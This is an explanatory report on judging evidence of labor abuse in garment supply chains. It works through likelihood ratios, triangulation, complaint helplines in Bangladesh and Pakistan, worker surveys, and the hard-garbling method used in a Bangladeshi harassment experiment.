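The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of getting that evidence if there is a violation, divided by the probability of getting it if there is none. Suppose a local labor group reports a violation at 80 percent of the factories that have one and at 20 percent of those that don't. Its report has a likelihood ratio of 80 divided by 20, or 4.

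The probability of a violation after such a report also depends on how common violations are among similar factories. If 10 percent of 1,000 factories have a violation, the group reports 80 of those 100 factories and 180 of the other 900. Only 80 of the 260 reported factories, or 31 percent, have a violation, so a reported factory probably has none, even though the source is fairly reliable.

Odds are quicker to use when there are several reports. A probability of 10 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives 4 to 9 after one report, or 31 percent again. If three sources report the violation independently, the ratios multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and the odds become 64 to 9, or about 88 percent. If the second and third sources only repeat the first, the probability stays at 31 percent.

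Reassuring evidence works the same way, with ratios below 1. The labor group in the example clears 20 percent of the factories that have a violation and 80 percent of those that don't, so a clean report has a ratio of one quarter.

| Evidence, starting from 10% | Combined ratio | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| One report of a violation | 4 | 31% |
| Three independent reports of a violation | 64 | 88% |
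| Three reports that repeat one source | 4 | 31% |
| One clean report | 1/4 | 2.7% |
| Three independent clean reports | 1/64 | 0.2% |
| Three clean reports that repeat one source | 1/4 | 2.7% |

Clean reports from real factories are often much weaker than this. Suppose 95 percent of workers at honest factories tell an interviewer that their pay is correct, and because of coaching, 90 percent of workers at cheating factories do too. The ratio is 90 divided by 95, so one such answer lowers the probability of a violation from 10 percent to only 9.5 percent. Twenty independent answers would lower it to under 4 percent, but the answers are not independent if one manager coached all 20 workers. A single complaint is stronger evidence because 10 percent of workers at cheating factories complain, compared with 5 percent at honest ones. That ratio of 2 raises the probability from 10 percent to 18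 percent.

The pollution audits in Gujarat are a rare case where ratios can be estimated from real data. When plants hired their own auditors, a clean reading had a ratio of 0.65 at best, so it cut the odds of a violation by only about 35%. Under the reformed rules, the best possible ratio was 0.14, which would cut the odds by about 86%.

For most substitutes, nobody has measured the ratio, so a number like 4 is a guess. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, still recommends that judges state a ratio for each piece of evidence, even a vague one. This is good advice for assurers too, because stating a ratio requires them to consider how often an honest factory would produce the same evidence, which a list of suspicious findings can easily leave out.

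### The argument for triangulation

Triangulation means using several kinds of evidence to reach one conclusion, in the hope that each makes up for the weaknesses of the others. Wasil and colleagues compare this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, so that the holes in one slice are covered by the next. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Each source is more likely to report a violation when there is one than when there is none.
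2. All the sources bear on the same violation, at the same site and in the same period.
3. The sources are independent, so that an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely.
4. The assurer has counted the sources that disagreed as well as those that agreed.

If all four are true, the ratios multiply, and even modest sources can together outweigh a low starting probability.

A source is useful if its ratio is even slightly above 1. A source whose reports have nothing to do with the truth has a ratio of exactly 1. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* calls such a source a "randomizer", and adding more of them does not change the estimate. An assurer can usually check that the sources concern the same site and period by reading them closely. ISA 500 already requires auditors to follow up when sources conflict, and the draft revision of ISA 330, on how auditors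 respond to risk, would forbid them to design their work in a way that favors corroborating evidence.

The weakest premise is that the sources are independent. Agreement between sources counts as corroboration only if they don't draw on one another or on a common origin, and documents often don't show where their information came from. Even sources that have never been in contact can be wrong for the same reason. Workers in different factories may all fear the same police force, and several analysts may all have bought the same faulty shipping data. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem among AI agents, where three agents that share an underlying model or a collection of documents may supply much less independent information than their three answers suggest.

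Even partial dependence between reports can remove most of the benefit of having several. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) models reports that each pass on what one fallible source said, with occasional mistakes of their own. Take three reports that are each right 80 percent of the time, as in the labor group example, and let the correlation between their being right be 0.5, halfway between independence and copying. The model's formula gives them a combined ratio of 6.3, which raises the probability of a violation from 10 percent to 41 percent, much closer to the 31 percent for copies than to the 88 percent for independent reports. Because the source may be wrong, even an unlimited number of reports from it would leave the probability at about 41 percent in this example.

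Agreement on an unusual detail can be a sign that two accounts are independent. Suppose two former workers who have never met both say that a supervisor kept their passports in a biscuit tin. They are unlikely to have both made up that detail. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, makes this point about eyewitnesses and recommends asking how probable the two statements are together if the claim is true and if it is false. But if a newspaper had already reported the detail, the second worker may have read it, and the match would prove very little.

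Using several sources also protects against a hidden flaw in any one of them. *A defense of Columbo* favors ten independent items with a ratio of 10 over one item with a ratio of ten billion. The two are mathematically equal, but any single item might turn out to be invalid. For example, a laboratory result might arise by chance only once in a million honest samples, but if sample mix-ups produce the same result once in a hundred, the ratio cannot exceed about 100.

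An assurer can trace each item of evidence to the person or instrument that first recorded the fact, and count items with the same origin as one. The assurer can also ask what single event could have made all the evidence wrong. Laboratory contamination could spoil a fiber test but would not affect a former worker's testimony, so the two can work well together when they bear on the same claim. But if the supplier chose both the sample and the worker, one dishonest manager could have made both misleading.

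## Complaints and what silence means

A supplier that chooses which workers an outsider may meet can shape everything the outsider hears. A complaint here means a report that a worker or neighbor makes without being asked, unlike a survey answer. It avoids that problem because the supplier doesn't choose who comes forward, and it can reach an assurer who has never been inside the factory. But it is still cooperation-dependent evidence, and a worker who complains usually has to keep working at the factory. Many workers therefore say nothing, and the assurer has to decide what their silence means.

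### From grievance to remedy

A worker can't use a channel she has never heard of. KnowTheChain, which benchmarks companies on forced labor, found that 76 percent of apparel and footwear companies said their suppliers' workers had a grievance channel. Only 35 percent could give examples of grievances from direct suppliers, and 5 percent could give any from further down the chain. KnowTheChain treats such examples as a rough sign that workers know a channel and trust it, though some companies may have examples they prefer not to publish. Amader Kotha ("Our Voice"), a helpline for garment workers in Bangladesh, spreads its toll-free number through training sessions, posters and a card that workers can keep with their factory ID, according to FashionUnited's *How useful are grievance mechanisms for garment workers?*

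A worker who knows the complaint line's number may still not call it if she could lose her job for doing so. The economics site VoxDev cites 2023 research in which people who reported violence by a co-worker suffered large losses of employment and earnings for at least five years. A worker who reports sexual harassment may also damage her own reputation, and she may not want to speak first if her colleagues might stay quiet.

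Boudreau, Chassang and González-Torres (2025) designed an experiment with Amader Kotha to test whether a "reporting escrow" reduces these risks. The helpline holds a report until a set number of workers have reported the same kind of misconduct on the same factory floor or by the same manager, then acts on it. A worker may therefore have to wait a long time for an investigation, and an assurer who sees only the released reports could mistake the held ones for silence.

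When a worker calls, an Amader Kotha operator grades the case by risk. Disputes over pay and termination count as low risk, while physical abuse, harassment and dangerous buildings count as high. The helpline notifies the factory or, in urgent cases, the buyer, who then prepares a plan to fix the problem. Operators close the case only when the factory and the worker both confirm that an investigation took place and the worker accepts the result.

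Complaints about physical problems are the easiest to check. The complaint channel of the Bangladesh Accord, a binding safety agreement between brands and unions, worked alongside an independent inspectorate, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report finds Accord's independent complaint mechanism protects workers* (2019). An inspectorate helps more with a cracked column, which an engineer can examine, than with a supervisor's insults. A successful complaint may lead to reinstatement, maternity pay or compensation for an injury (International Accord, *Expansion of the Worker Complaints Mechanism in Bangladesh*, 2025).

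### Who runs the channel

Managers who run their own complaint box decide where to hang it, who opens it and what happens to the people who use it. Because they control evidence that could embarrass them, an assurer can learn little from hearing that the box was empty.

Bangladesh has two large complaint channels outside the factories' control. Both grew out of the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza building, which killed more than 1,100 people. The Accord dates from that year, and a local successor, the RMG Sustainability Council (RSC), has run its complaint channel since June 2020. Factories have a reason to respond because the Accord bars its member brands from buying from non-compliant suppliers, as Prothom Alo's *Complaints about safety in Bangladesh factories hit high* explains.

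A separate group of buyers launched the Amader Kotha helpline in 2014. Phulki, a Bangladeshi nonprofit, now operates it with two companies, LRQA and the Cahn Group. Buyers subscribe on behalf of their suppliers, so the helpline is independent of the factories but not of the buyers. FashionUnited reports that 85 percent of callers are willing to give the helpline their name, but only 22 percent would let the factory know it.

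The table's 2018 figures come from Karim (2019), *Complaints about safety in Bangladesh factories hit a high in 2018*, and from Prothom Alo. The figures for the Accord's successor come from the RSC's *Occupational Safety and Health Complaints Mechanism* (2023).

| Channel | Period | Volume | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Accord | 2018 | 662 complaints | About a third of complaints resolved; a similar share outside its mandate |
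| RSC | June 2020 to June 2023 | 4,672 complaints, 1,217 of them on safety and health | 505 resolved |
| Amader Kotha | July 2014 to January 2026 | Almost 520,000 calls | More than 80% of substantive issues resolved, as of 2018 |

None of these outcomes shows what share of complaints an investigator found to be true. RSC's 505 resolved cases equal 41 percent of its safety and health complaints, but the rest could include open and withdrawn cases as well as mistaken ones. RSC's *Archive of complaints closed by Accord* marks some cases "Not processed". In one from May 2020, workers said their factory kept turning them away and they didn't know whether they still had jobs. The Accord gave the complainant contact details for government inspectors because the factory was not one of its listed suppliers. An assurer would be wrong to count that complaint as unfounded.

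Workers also report many problems that the channel does not cover. About three quarters of the complaints to RSC included matters other than safety and health. RSC passes these matters on to the factory's management and to the brands and unions concerned. Among the safety and health complaints, only 78 were about structural, fire, electrical or boiler safety, while 248 were about COVID-19. The International Accord planned to add wages, contracts and other labor issues from November 2025, but by February 2026 the expansion was on hold.

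Only 29 of RSC's complaints alleged retaliation for an earlier complaint. That number can't be used to measure how common retaliation is, because a worker who lost her job for complaining may not complain again.

### Eight factories in Pakistan

*Silenced* (Bryher and Kettell, 2026), a study for the British campaign group Labour Behind the Label, describes in more detail the channels that workers are afraid to use. Local advocates interviewed 255 workers from eight export factories between January and June 2025, away from the workplace and in a local language. Eighty percent had no copy of their contract. Only 6 percent took home less than the minimum wage for unskilled work, but 65 percent earned less than the law required for their skill level and overtime.

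Some workers said their factories had put complaint boxes under cameras. The researchers saw notice boards with hotline numbers in full view of the factory floor, where others could see a worker writing a number down. When the researchers asked about the hotlines, workers either didn't know how the factory would handle a complaint or didn't trust it to do so properly. A worker at Artistic Milliners, a denim maker in Karachi, told them, "We all know, if you file a complaint, you will be terminated."

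The most serious account of retaliation comes from Combined Fabrics in Lahore. Workers in the sewing section said about 50 people from the jackets section went to management together in January 2026 to ask for a larger profit-share bonus. They said the factory dismissed the whole jackets section the next day and immediately hired replacements. The account is second-hand, and the brand responses that Bryher and Kettell summarize do not address it. Workers who believe it have a reason to keep quiet, even if some details are wrong.

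Recruitment may add to the pressure. Bryher and Kettell cite a survey by Arisa, a Dutch human rights group, in which 89 percent of workers at major Pakistani suppliers had found their job through a personal contact. A worker may therefore owe her job to the supervisor she wants to complain about. Most of the 126 garment workers Arisa interviewed also had no formal grievance mechanism, according to texfash's *Invisible Stitches*.

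The sample comes from a campaign group and is not random. Staff at legal-aid centers chose the factories partly because they were nearby and had workers the staff could reach. The 255 workers made up less than 1 percent of the roughly 30,000 at the sites, but how the advocates found them matters more than the sample's size, because workers with grievances may have been more willing to talk. The 65 percent figure therefore can't be applied to Pakistan's garment industry as a whole, and the study doesn't report how many factories had a box under a camera.

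The answers differed a good deal between factories, however. At Interloop in Faisalabad, only 7 percent reported wages below the level for their skill, and overtime was optional and paid at the legal double rate. At Rajby Industries in Karachi, 100 percent reported forced overtime. If the interviewers had simply been collecting grievances, the factories would probably have looked more alike.

Brands that followed up got conflicting results. A joint investigation involving Next found US Apparel in Lahore compliant with the law, while H&M identified gaps in pay there and at a second factory. A survey that Carrefour commissioned at Tauseef Enterprises supported the study's findings. Levi's found no support for the findings from Combined Fabrics in an existing assessment of the factory, but that is weak evidence if workers were afraid to speak during the assessment.

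Pakistani workers do complain when they can do so outside the factory. MyVox, a case-recording tool that legal-aid centers use in Lahore, Faisalabad and Karachi, logged 2,128 cases in 2025, covering 4,287 violations. Wages were the most common subject. An empty complaint box inside a factory is therefore no proof that workers are content, though we can't tell from these cases how many workers never came forward.

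### What silence is worth

Suppose 300 of 1,000 similar sites have abuse, so the probability at any one site is 30 percent. With a reasonably good complaint channel, 40 percent of the sites with abuse produce a complaint in a year, and so do 5 percent of the others, because of a misunderstanding or a grudge. That leaves 180 silent sites with abuse and 665 without it, so the probability of abuse at a silent site is 180 in 845, or about 21 percent.

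If fear cuts the two rates to 2 percent and 1 percent, 294 sites with abuse and 693 without it stay silent. The probability of abuse after silence is then 294 in 987, or about 30 percent, so the assurer has learned almost nothing from the silence. The table adds a third channel that nearly everyone trusts.

| Channel | Sites with abuse that complain | Sites without abuse that complain | Probability of abuse after silence | Probability after a complaint |
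|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 90% | 10% | 4.5% | 79% |
| Usable | 40% | 5% | 21% | 77% |
| Feared | 2% | 1% | 30% | 46% |

Silence is strong reassurance only in the first row, where almost every site with abuse would have produced a complaint. The assurer usually doesn't know which row applies. If the channel seems equally likely to be usable or feared, silence lowers the probability of abuse to about 26 percent. A second silent year would add less reassurance than the first, because the same fear could explain both. The same calculation applies to an AI company whose employees have reported no incidents.

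Workers may also be most afraid to complain where conditions are worst, since a manager who hits workers is probably willing to fire them for it. If only 1 percent of sites with abuse produced a complaint, and 5 percent of other sites did, silence would slightly raise the probability of abuse, to 31 percent.

These rates are invented, but an experiment at a large Bangladeshi garment manufacturer gives some idea of how much workers hold back. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed workers by phone. When interviewers asked directly, 1.5 percent reported physical harassment, 1.8 percent sexual harassment and 9.9 percent threatening behavior. For other workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so nobody could tell whether a particular worker had made one. After correction for these automatic complaints,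 reports of physical harassment were 290 percent higher than under direct questioning, reports of sexual harassment 271 percent higher and reports of threats 45 percent higher.

If the higher figures are right, direct questions picked up only about a quarter of the physical and sexual harassment, but over two thirds of the threats. The true shares could be lower if some workers didn't trust the protection, or higher if deniability encouraged false reports.

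A helpline may pick up even less than a direct question. Before their escrow experiment, Boudreau, Chassang and González-Torres counted about 0.014 urgent calls per factory per month, or about one every six years. Urgent calls include those about physical and sexual harassment. The Amader Kotha helpline covers an average of about 1,700 workers per factory. If 1.5 percent of them would report physical harassment when asked, as at the manufacturer in the survey, about 26 workers per factory would report it. The comparison is rough because the factories differ, but it suggests that a year without an urgent call is normal even where harassment occurs.

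### When complaints rise

The number of complaints depends on how many incidents of abuse occur and what share of them workers report. If a factory has 100 incidents a year and workers report 5 percent of them, it receives five complaints. If incidents then fall to 50 and workers report 20 percent, it receives ten, so complaints have doubled even though there is half as much abuse.

According to Karim, trade unions read the Accord's record of 662 complaints in 2018 as a sign that the channel was working. The International Accord also cites more than 4,000 safety and health complaints to date as proof of workers' trust. Both have an interest in that interpretation, and a high count alone can't confirm it. Calls to Amader Kotha rose fourfold in three weeks early in the COVID-19 pandemic, according to WBCSD's *Keeping open lines of communication with workers is critical during COVID-19*. Workers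 were calling about the virus, wages and factory closures, so the increase came mainly from the pandemic and its effects.

Complaint counts can also mislead when programs cover different numbers of workers. The Accord's channel in Pakistan had received 780 complaints by August 31, 2026, according to Textalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands*. That is about a sixth of the number RSC received in Bangladesh in three years, but the Pakistan program covers 522,549 workers and the Bangladesh program covers 2.8 million. Per 1,000 workers now covered, Pakistan had 1.5 complaints and Bangladesh had 1.7, although the totals span different periods.

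The clearest way to tell whether more complaints reflect more trust or more abuse is to change how easily workers can report and see what happens. Boudreau, Chassang and González-Torres trained workers at 167 factories to use the helpline, and in their preliminary results, non-urgent calls then rose by 44 percent. The training is very unlikely to have made conditions that much worse, so most of the increase must have come from workers reporting problems they would previously have kept to themselves.

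An assurer can also measure conditions through a second channel. G²LM|LIC's *Whistleblowing and Worker Wellbeing* describes a design that combines helpline records with worker surveys and an anonymous vote on employer misconduct. If calls rise while the survey and the vote stay level, workers are probably reporting more of what happens. If all three rise, conditions may be getting worse, though greater trust could affect the survey too.

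Without such data, the assurer can look at who is calling. Women made up about 14 percent of Amader Kotha's callers at the start and now make up as much as 45 percent, still below their share of the workforce. Women becoming more willing to call explains a change that large better than a sudden worsening of their treatment alone.

Workers may trust a channel for one kind of problem but not for another. The training that raised non-urgent calls by 44 percent had no detectable effect on urgent ones. If a factory's workers often call about unpaid overtime, the channel works for pay problems, and if those calls stop, an assurer has some reason to think that pay has improved. The same workers' silence about harassment is much weaker evidence if they have never called about it.

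## Worker surveys outside the auditor's visit

In a worker survey, an assurer questions a sample of workers by phone, through an app or in interviews away from the factory. Workers who would never call a helpline may still answer when asked. Unlike a complaint line, a survey also includes workers who report no problem, so the assurer can estimate how common a problem is. Workers still have to agree to answer, and many are wary for the same reasons that keep others from complaining.

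### Finding and questioning the sample

The assurer needs a sampling frame, the list of people from which the sample is drawn. For their harassment survey at the Bangladeshi garment manufacturer, Boudreau and colleagues used the employee lists of two plants with 7,727 workers. They left out small teams and certain departments, then sampled men and women separately within each of the remaining 112 teams. The company's human resources department supplied the phone numbers.

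An assurer shut out of a factory seldom gets a list of its workers. LaborVoices, a company that surveys workers for buyers, recruits them in the neighborhoods where they live rather than at the factory. The workers then call a toll-free number and answer an automated questionnaire. Suppliers often don't know a survey is under way, according to Rende Taylor and Shih (2019), in *Worker feedback technologies and combatting modern slavery in global supply chains*. But without a list, nobody can tell what share of the workforce heard about the survey, or whether the workers who called had more grievances than the rest.

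The timing of the questions also matters. In Bangladesh, interviewers called outside working hours and used the first call only to introduce the survey and ask the worker to suggest a time when she could talk in private. Laborlink, a phone survey tool owned by the audit firm ELEVATE, ran 12-question surveys alongside scheduled audits. With that timing, a manager who coaches workers for the audit also prepares them for the survey.

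Migrant workers may not understand an auditor's questions. *Testing Apprise Audit in Thailand* (Thinyane and Sassetti, 2019) describes a study of audit practice in which 44 percent of auditors spoke one language and 51 percent spoke two. A phone or app survey can use recorded questions in many languages, which also helps workers who cannot read.

Some surveys pay respondents, usually in phone credit. Payment attracts workers who have no complaint to make, which helps in estimating how common a problem is. It doesn't make frightened workers more candid, and some workers have not received the credit they were promised.

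Boudreau and colleagues tried to recruit 3,578 workers, calling each up to nine times, and surveyed 2,245 of them, or 63 percent. They never reached most of the others, probably because the phone numbers were out of date. Of the workers they reached, 96 percent agreed to take part.

Survey results can be distorted if the workers who did not answer had different experiences from those who did. If 10 percent of respondents report abuse, but 30 percent of the 37 percent who did not answer have suffered it, the true figure for all workers is about 17 percent. In Bangladesh, the response rate was similar in teams with many reports of harassment and teams with few, but slightly lower where more workers reported threats.

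Workers will also want to know who sees their answers. When a buyer commissions a survey, whoever pays typically owns the data. Ulula, another survey company, gives buyers and suppliers real-time access to results, but only buyers can see combined results for several suppliers. In Bangladesh, the researchers told workers that senior management would receive only aggregate results.

### Tools for buyers and tools for workers

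Rende Taylor and Shih studied how the purpose of such tools affects the results. They compared tools built for due diligence, the checks buyers make on their suppliers, with tools built to help workers get information or redress. They interviewed developers, donors, buyers, suppliers, recruiters and labor groups, and held focus groups with workers. Their fieldwork covered Bangladesh, Malaysia, Mexico, Myanmar, Nepal, Thailand and the United States.

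| | Built for buyers' due diligence | Built to help workers |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Laborlink, LaborVoices' Symphony, Ulula | Contratados, Golden Dreams, Shuvayatra, Amader Kotha |
| Operator | For-profit companies | Mostly nonprofits |
| What workers can report | Mostly fixed answers to the client's questions | Problems they choose to raise |
| Payment for taking part | Yes | No |
| Connection to buyers | Direct | Usually none |
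| Forced labor and trafficking | Rarely found | Regularly found |

The right-hand column also lists tools other than surveys. Contratados and Golden Dreams let migrants review recruiters and employers, and Amader Kotha is the Bangladeshi helpline.

The buyers' tools rarely found forced labor, partly because the developers chose not to look for it. The developers said they collected information only on issues their clients were prepared to deal with. A report of forced labor would have required caseworkers, or at least someone to refer the worker to, and the developers wanted neither. One told the researchers, "We just want mass 'boring' data." Another said suppliers would not show the company the hardest problems. A consultant who managed one of these surveys in the field said it took one day and avoided the subject of housing, although some workers lived in overcrowded warehouses with little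 ventilation.

If a questionnaire has no questions about debts to recruiters, confiscated passports or freedom to leave, a clean result is no evidence about forced labor, however many workers answer.

The organizations behind the workers' tools employed lawyers, counselors and caseworkers, so a worker who described a problem might get help with it. But most of these organizations had no arrangement for sharing what they learned with the companies that bought from the employer. A former migrant in Mexico who promoted Contratados also said that most people read its reviews without writing any, and that some feared a recruiter could identify them if only a few workers had gone to the same job.

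Rende Taylor and Shih see paying workers to answer surveys as a further sign that workers placed little value on the buyers' tools. This sign is less convincing, because a worker who looks up a recruiter on Golden Dreams gets something useful, while a survey respondent may get nothing unless the company pays her.

The study has a conflict of interest. Rende Taylor leads the Issara Institute, which developed Golden Dreams, and Issara researchers helped with the fieldwork and drafting. The article describes Golden Dreams favorably. But the most damaging evidence against the buyers' tools comes from the developers of those tools, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate the tools' limitations. The quotations are anonymous, so readers can't check who said what.

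The comparison is also uneven because people often contact a legal-aid group when they are already in trouble. Its caseworkers would therefore see more forced labor than a surveyor who sampled factory workers at random, even if everyone answered honestly. Rende Taylor and Shih give no detection rates and did not test two tools on the same workforce. They recruited workers through the tools' operators and spoke to them in groups of about five to ten to make it harder for employers to trace a remark to one person, though people may be less willing to discuss private matters in a group. The researchers could find no workers who had used Worker Connect, an app for construction workers in the Gulf. The study therefore shows that buyers' surveys were poorly designed to find forced labor, but not how much a well-designed survey would find.

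### The Apprise trials

Apprise Audit was designed to ask workers about sensitive subjects without an interviewer hearing their answers. The United Nations University's institute in Macau developed it with the Mekong Club, an anti-slavery organization that works with companies. A worker listens to recorded questions in her own language and answers on a smartphone app, which sends her responses to a server.

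The developers wanted an alternative to group interviews, which 90 percent of auditors in their baseline study said they used. Thinyane and Sassetti observed a pilot in Thailand in March 2019, after the clothing company VF Corporation and the sourcing company Li & Fung agreed to test the app. Many of the workers they met, including one who had worked in factories for two decades, had never spoken to an auditor.

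In two factories, several women answered "yes" when the app asked whether anyone had forced them to take a pregnancy test. The auditor at one factory followed up with interviews. One woman said she had needed a test as part of a health check, while another had not. The factory's management had no set requirements for health checks, so the auditor recommended that it adopt some. The other factory's written requirements did not include a pregnancy test, but recruitment agencies may have demanded one. Without the app, the auditors would probably have missed the problem, but they still needed interviews and documents to look for its cause.

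The developers tested Apprise with companies in 13 countries. EQUALS (2019), a partnership for gender equality in technology, published the developers' finding that migrant workers, particularly women, felt more comfortable with the app than with in-person interviews. Sassetti, Mera and Thinyane (2019) present the pilot's results in *Apprise Audit Impact Assessment*, but they belonged to the organizations that had built the app. Workers who feel comfortable also may not answer truthfully, so a proper test would compare their answers in the app with an independent record of conditions.

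United Nations University's *Thailand Case Study to Amplify Modern Workers' Voices through Technology* (2020) is more cautious, describing it as unclear whether such apps can represent a diverse workforce or whether their findings will lead to investigations that help workers leave exploitative jobs. Apprise also has a more basic limitation as a substitute for an audit. Its trials took place during audits and required someone to enter the factory and hand workers a phone. A Winrock International paper discusses using the app when Covid-19 disrupted audits, but a version for workers' own phones would have to reach them without the factory's help.

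### How hard garbling works

An app can keep an interviewer from hearing a worker's answer, but she may still fear that someone will later find the answer on the server. One remedy is randomized response, a method from 1965. The worker secretly rolls a die, says "yes" if it lands on 1 or 2, and otherwise tells the truth. A manager who learns that she said "yes" can't be sure that she was complaining.

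The method fails if workers don't follow the instructions. A frightened worker who rolls a 1 may say "no" anyway, and if most workers do this, a "yes" again points to a genuine complaint. Boudreau and colleagues cite research showing that such noncompliance is common. Hard garbling avoids this problem because the survey system adds the noise. The system records every "yes" as "yes" but changes a random share of the "no" answers to "yes".

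The surveyor can subtract the false complaints from the total, though not from any one person's record. Let *t* be the share of workers who answer "yes" and *p* the share of "no" answers that the system changes. The recorded share of "yes" answers, *r*, is then

r = t + p(1 − t)

and solving for *t* gives

t = (r − p) / (1 − p).

Suppose the system changes 20 percent of "no" answers to "yes", and 28 percent of the recorded answers are "yes". The estimated share of workers who actually answered "yes" is (0.28 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 10 percent. In a survey of 1,000 workers, 100 answered "yes" and 900 answered "no", and the system changed 180 of the 900. Only 100 of the 280 recorded complaints are genuine, so each has about a 36 percent chance of being genuine. The 10 percent is the true rate of abuse only if every worker answered honestly.

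The noise makes the estimate less precise. In a sample of 50 workers with a 10 percent rate, the typical chance error is about 4 percentage points with a direct question and 8 with hard garbling. A surveyor can reduce the error from garbling to about 5 points by fixing the number of answers marked for change in advance, for example 2 in every 10. But this weakens the protection, because someone who knew that number and found five complaints in ten records would know that at least three were genuine.

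### The Bangladesh experiment

The manufacturer's senior managers wanted feedback from workers to guide their personnel policies, and an institute at BRAC University in Bangladesh carried out the survey. The researchers randomly assigned the 2,245 workers to nine groups. Some workers answered direct questions, and others answered under hard garbling at a rate of 20 percent. The interviewers were all women. In some groups, they also chatted with workers to build trust, or did not ask for the names of the workers' supervisors and teams.

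Each worker heard a list of actions, such as hitting or sexual remarks, and said whether her line supervisor had done any of them to her in the past year. She didn't have to say which. The table shows the results for all groups combined. The last column is calculated from the estimated rates and the 20 percent garbling rate.

| Reported harassment | Direct question | Hard garbling | Chance that a recorded "yes" was genuine |
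|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 8.7% | 13.5% | 44% |
| Physical harassment | 1.9% | 5.7% | 23% |
| Sexual harassment | 2.8% | 7.7% | 29% |

The 290 and 271 percent increases mentioned earlier, in reports of physical and sexual harassment, make the effect look larger because they are measured against a single group of about 400 workers, only six or seven of whom reported each kind. Across all the groups, such reports roughly tripled. The increases of more than 4 percentage points are still unlikely to be due to chance.

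Neither friendly conversation nor leaving out names had a clear effect on its own, but there were signs that they strengthened the effect of garbling. Conversation may have made men less willing to report, perhaps because they distrusted small talk from a woman they didn't know.

Boudreau and colleagues checked whether workers' confusion could explain the results. About 9 percent of workers in the garbling groups got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When the researchers counted all those workers' answers as "no", garbling still raised reports of each kind of harassment by almost 4 percentage points. The researchers also discarded 101 interviews by one interviewer who had not followed the procedure for entering answers.

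The reason garbling worked is less certain. The interviewers told workers in the garbling groups that the system made it safe to report a problem, and that reassurance alone might have persuaded some of them. The interviewers also asked everyone directly whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave, and the garbling groups did not report more of this. That suggests workers were responding to the protection on particular questions. The researchers say they can't settle this and propose a test in which the interviewer gives the same assurances but the system changes only one answer in 100.

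Workers might also have used the protection to make false accusations. The researchers assumed they did not, given the stigma of reporting harassment. If workers had falsely accused supervisors to get promoted, the effect should have been strongest among those with enough schooling to be promoted, but there was no such pattern. Still, nobody had an independent count of the harassment. The higher figures are probably closer to the truth, because it is more plausible that fear of retaliation kept workers silent than that ambition produced the extra reports.

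### Why the result is a rate

A company couldn't fairly dismiss a supervisor because of one garbled report, since a recorded complaint of physical harassment in this survey had less than a one-in-four chance of being genuine. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), a summary by the researchers, suggests that training or a more thorough yearly review might be appropriate, while dismissal would need further investigation. The uncertainty that protects the worker also means that no one can use the survey to identify her and offer help.

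Hard garbling can still show how widespread a problem is. The researchers estimated that at least one respondent reported threats in 72 percent of production teams, sexual harassment in 40 percent and physical harassment in 25 percent. With so many teams affected, the company could not solve the problem by dismissing a few supervisors.

They also concluded that victims were often isolated. Among teams with at least one report of sexual harassment, only 8 percent had a second, so an employer who waits for two victims before acting would miss most cases. But this estimate came from interviews with only about seven workers per team, and the teams averaged 53 workers. At the estimated harassment rate of 7.7 percent, a team of that size would have about four victims, most of whom the researchers never interviewed. *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, a summary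 from J-PAL, a research center for randomized trials, mistakenly gives seven as the average team size.

A rate can support a conclusion such as "harassment by supervisors is common at this manufacturer", which may be all an assurer needs. It is much less useful for detecting rare but severe abuse. If two people in a workforce of 1,000 are in forced labor, a garbled survey of everyone would record about 200 false complaints alongside the two real ones. To find those two people, the assurer would need a safe way for them to identify themselves.

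### The dispute over "worker voice"

Companies market many of these surveys as "worker voice". LeBaron, Anner and Kyritsis (2019), in *New buzzword, same problem*, argue that adding a survey to a social audit doesn't fix the audit's main flaws. The buyer still pays for the audit and decides what to do with the results, and the worker still has no protection from retaliation. They quote ELEVATE's statement that thousands of factory audits in China had found one report of harassment. In their view, better methods won't help much while buyers keep pushing down prices and suppliers profit from suppressing unions. They favor binding agreements that workers help to write and enforce. Kyritsis worked for a network that promotes such agreements.

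In replies collected by Rende Taylor and Shih, survey companies mostly argued that critics expect too much of a survey. One developer said the company only provided the infrastructure and others had to decide what to do with the data. Another wanted to compare suppliers with one another so that they would compete on working conditions. A third argued that fixed answers protect workers, because a surveyor who asks only what the employer wants to know can't collect anything dangerous. This may be true, but such a survey is also unlikely to find anything serious. When asked about retaliation, one developer said the company didn't think it had ever happened to an individual respondent, though a company with few field staff might not have heard about it.

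Providers on the workers' side reply that surveys can work if they are part of a system that also helps people. In *Worker Voice in the Fight Against Forced Labour*, Linn (2026), a manager at the Issara Institute, describes a network that the institute started in 2023, in which unions and civil society groups share a system for managing workers' cases. She reports that more than 165,000 workers "accessed remedies" through the network in 2024 and that workers have received about $2 million since 2021. Even if all $2 million had gone to the 2024 workers, each would have received only about $12, so most of the remedies were probably not money.

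In one of her examples, two participants in a training session for migrant workers mentioned that they had paid recruitment fees of $110 to $330. With the employer's support, Issara surveyed the workforce about fees and found nearly 200 people who had paid them, and reimbursement followed. The survey succeeded because Issara knew from the earlier remarks what to ask and could offer workers something for answering.

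LeBaron, Anner and Kyritsis are more convincing about remedies than about measurement. The Bangladesh survey gave workers no new power over their employer, yet it estimated harassment much better than direct questions did. But the survey's researchers chose the questions, and a buyer who can remove unwelcome questions can make even the best survey method useless.

### Surveys under surveillance

The Bangladesh results are most likely to apply where workers fear a supervisor and someone more powerful wants honest answers. Senior managers had invited the researchers in, and the factories announced the survey over their loudspeakers. If the owner is responsible for the abuse, an assurer would have to find workers' phone numbers some other way and earn their trust without the employer's endorsement. The hard garbling formula would still work, but workers might be less willing to say "yes".

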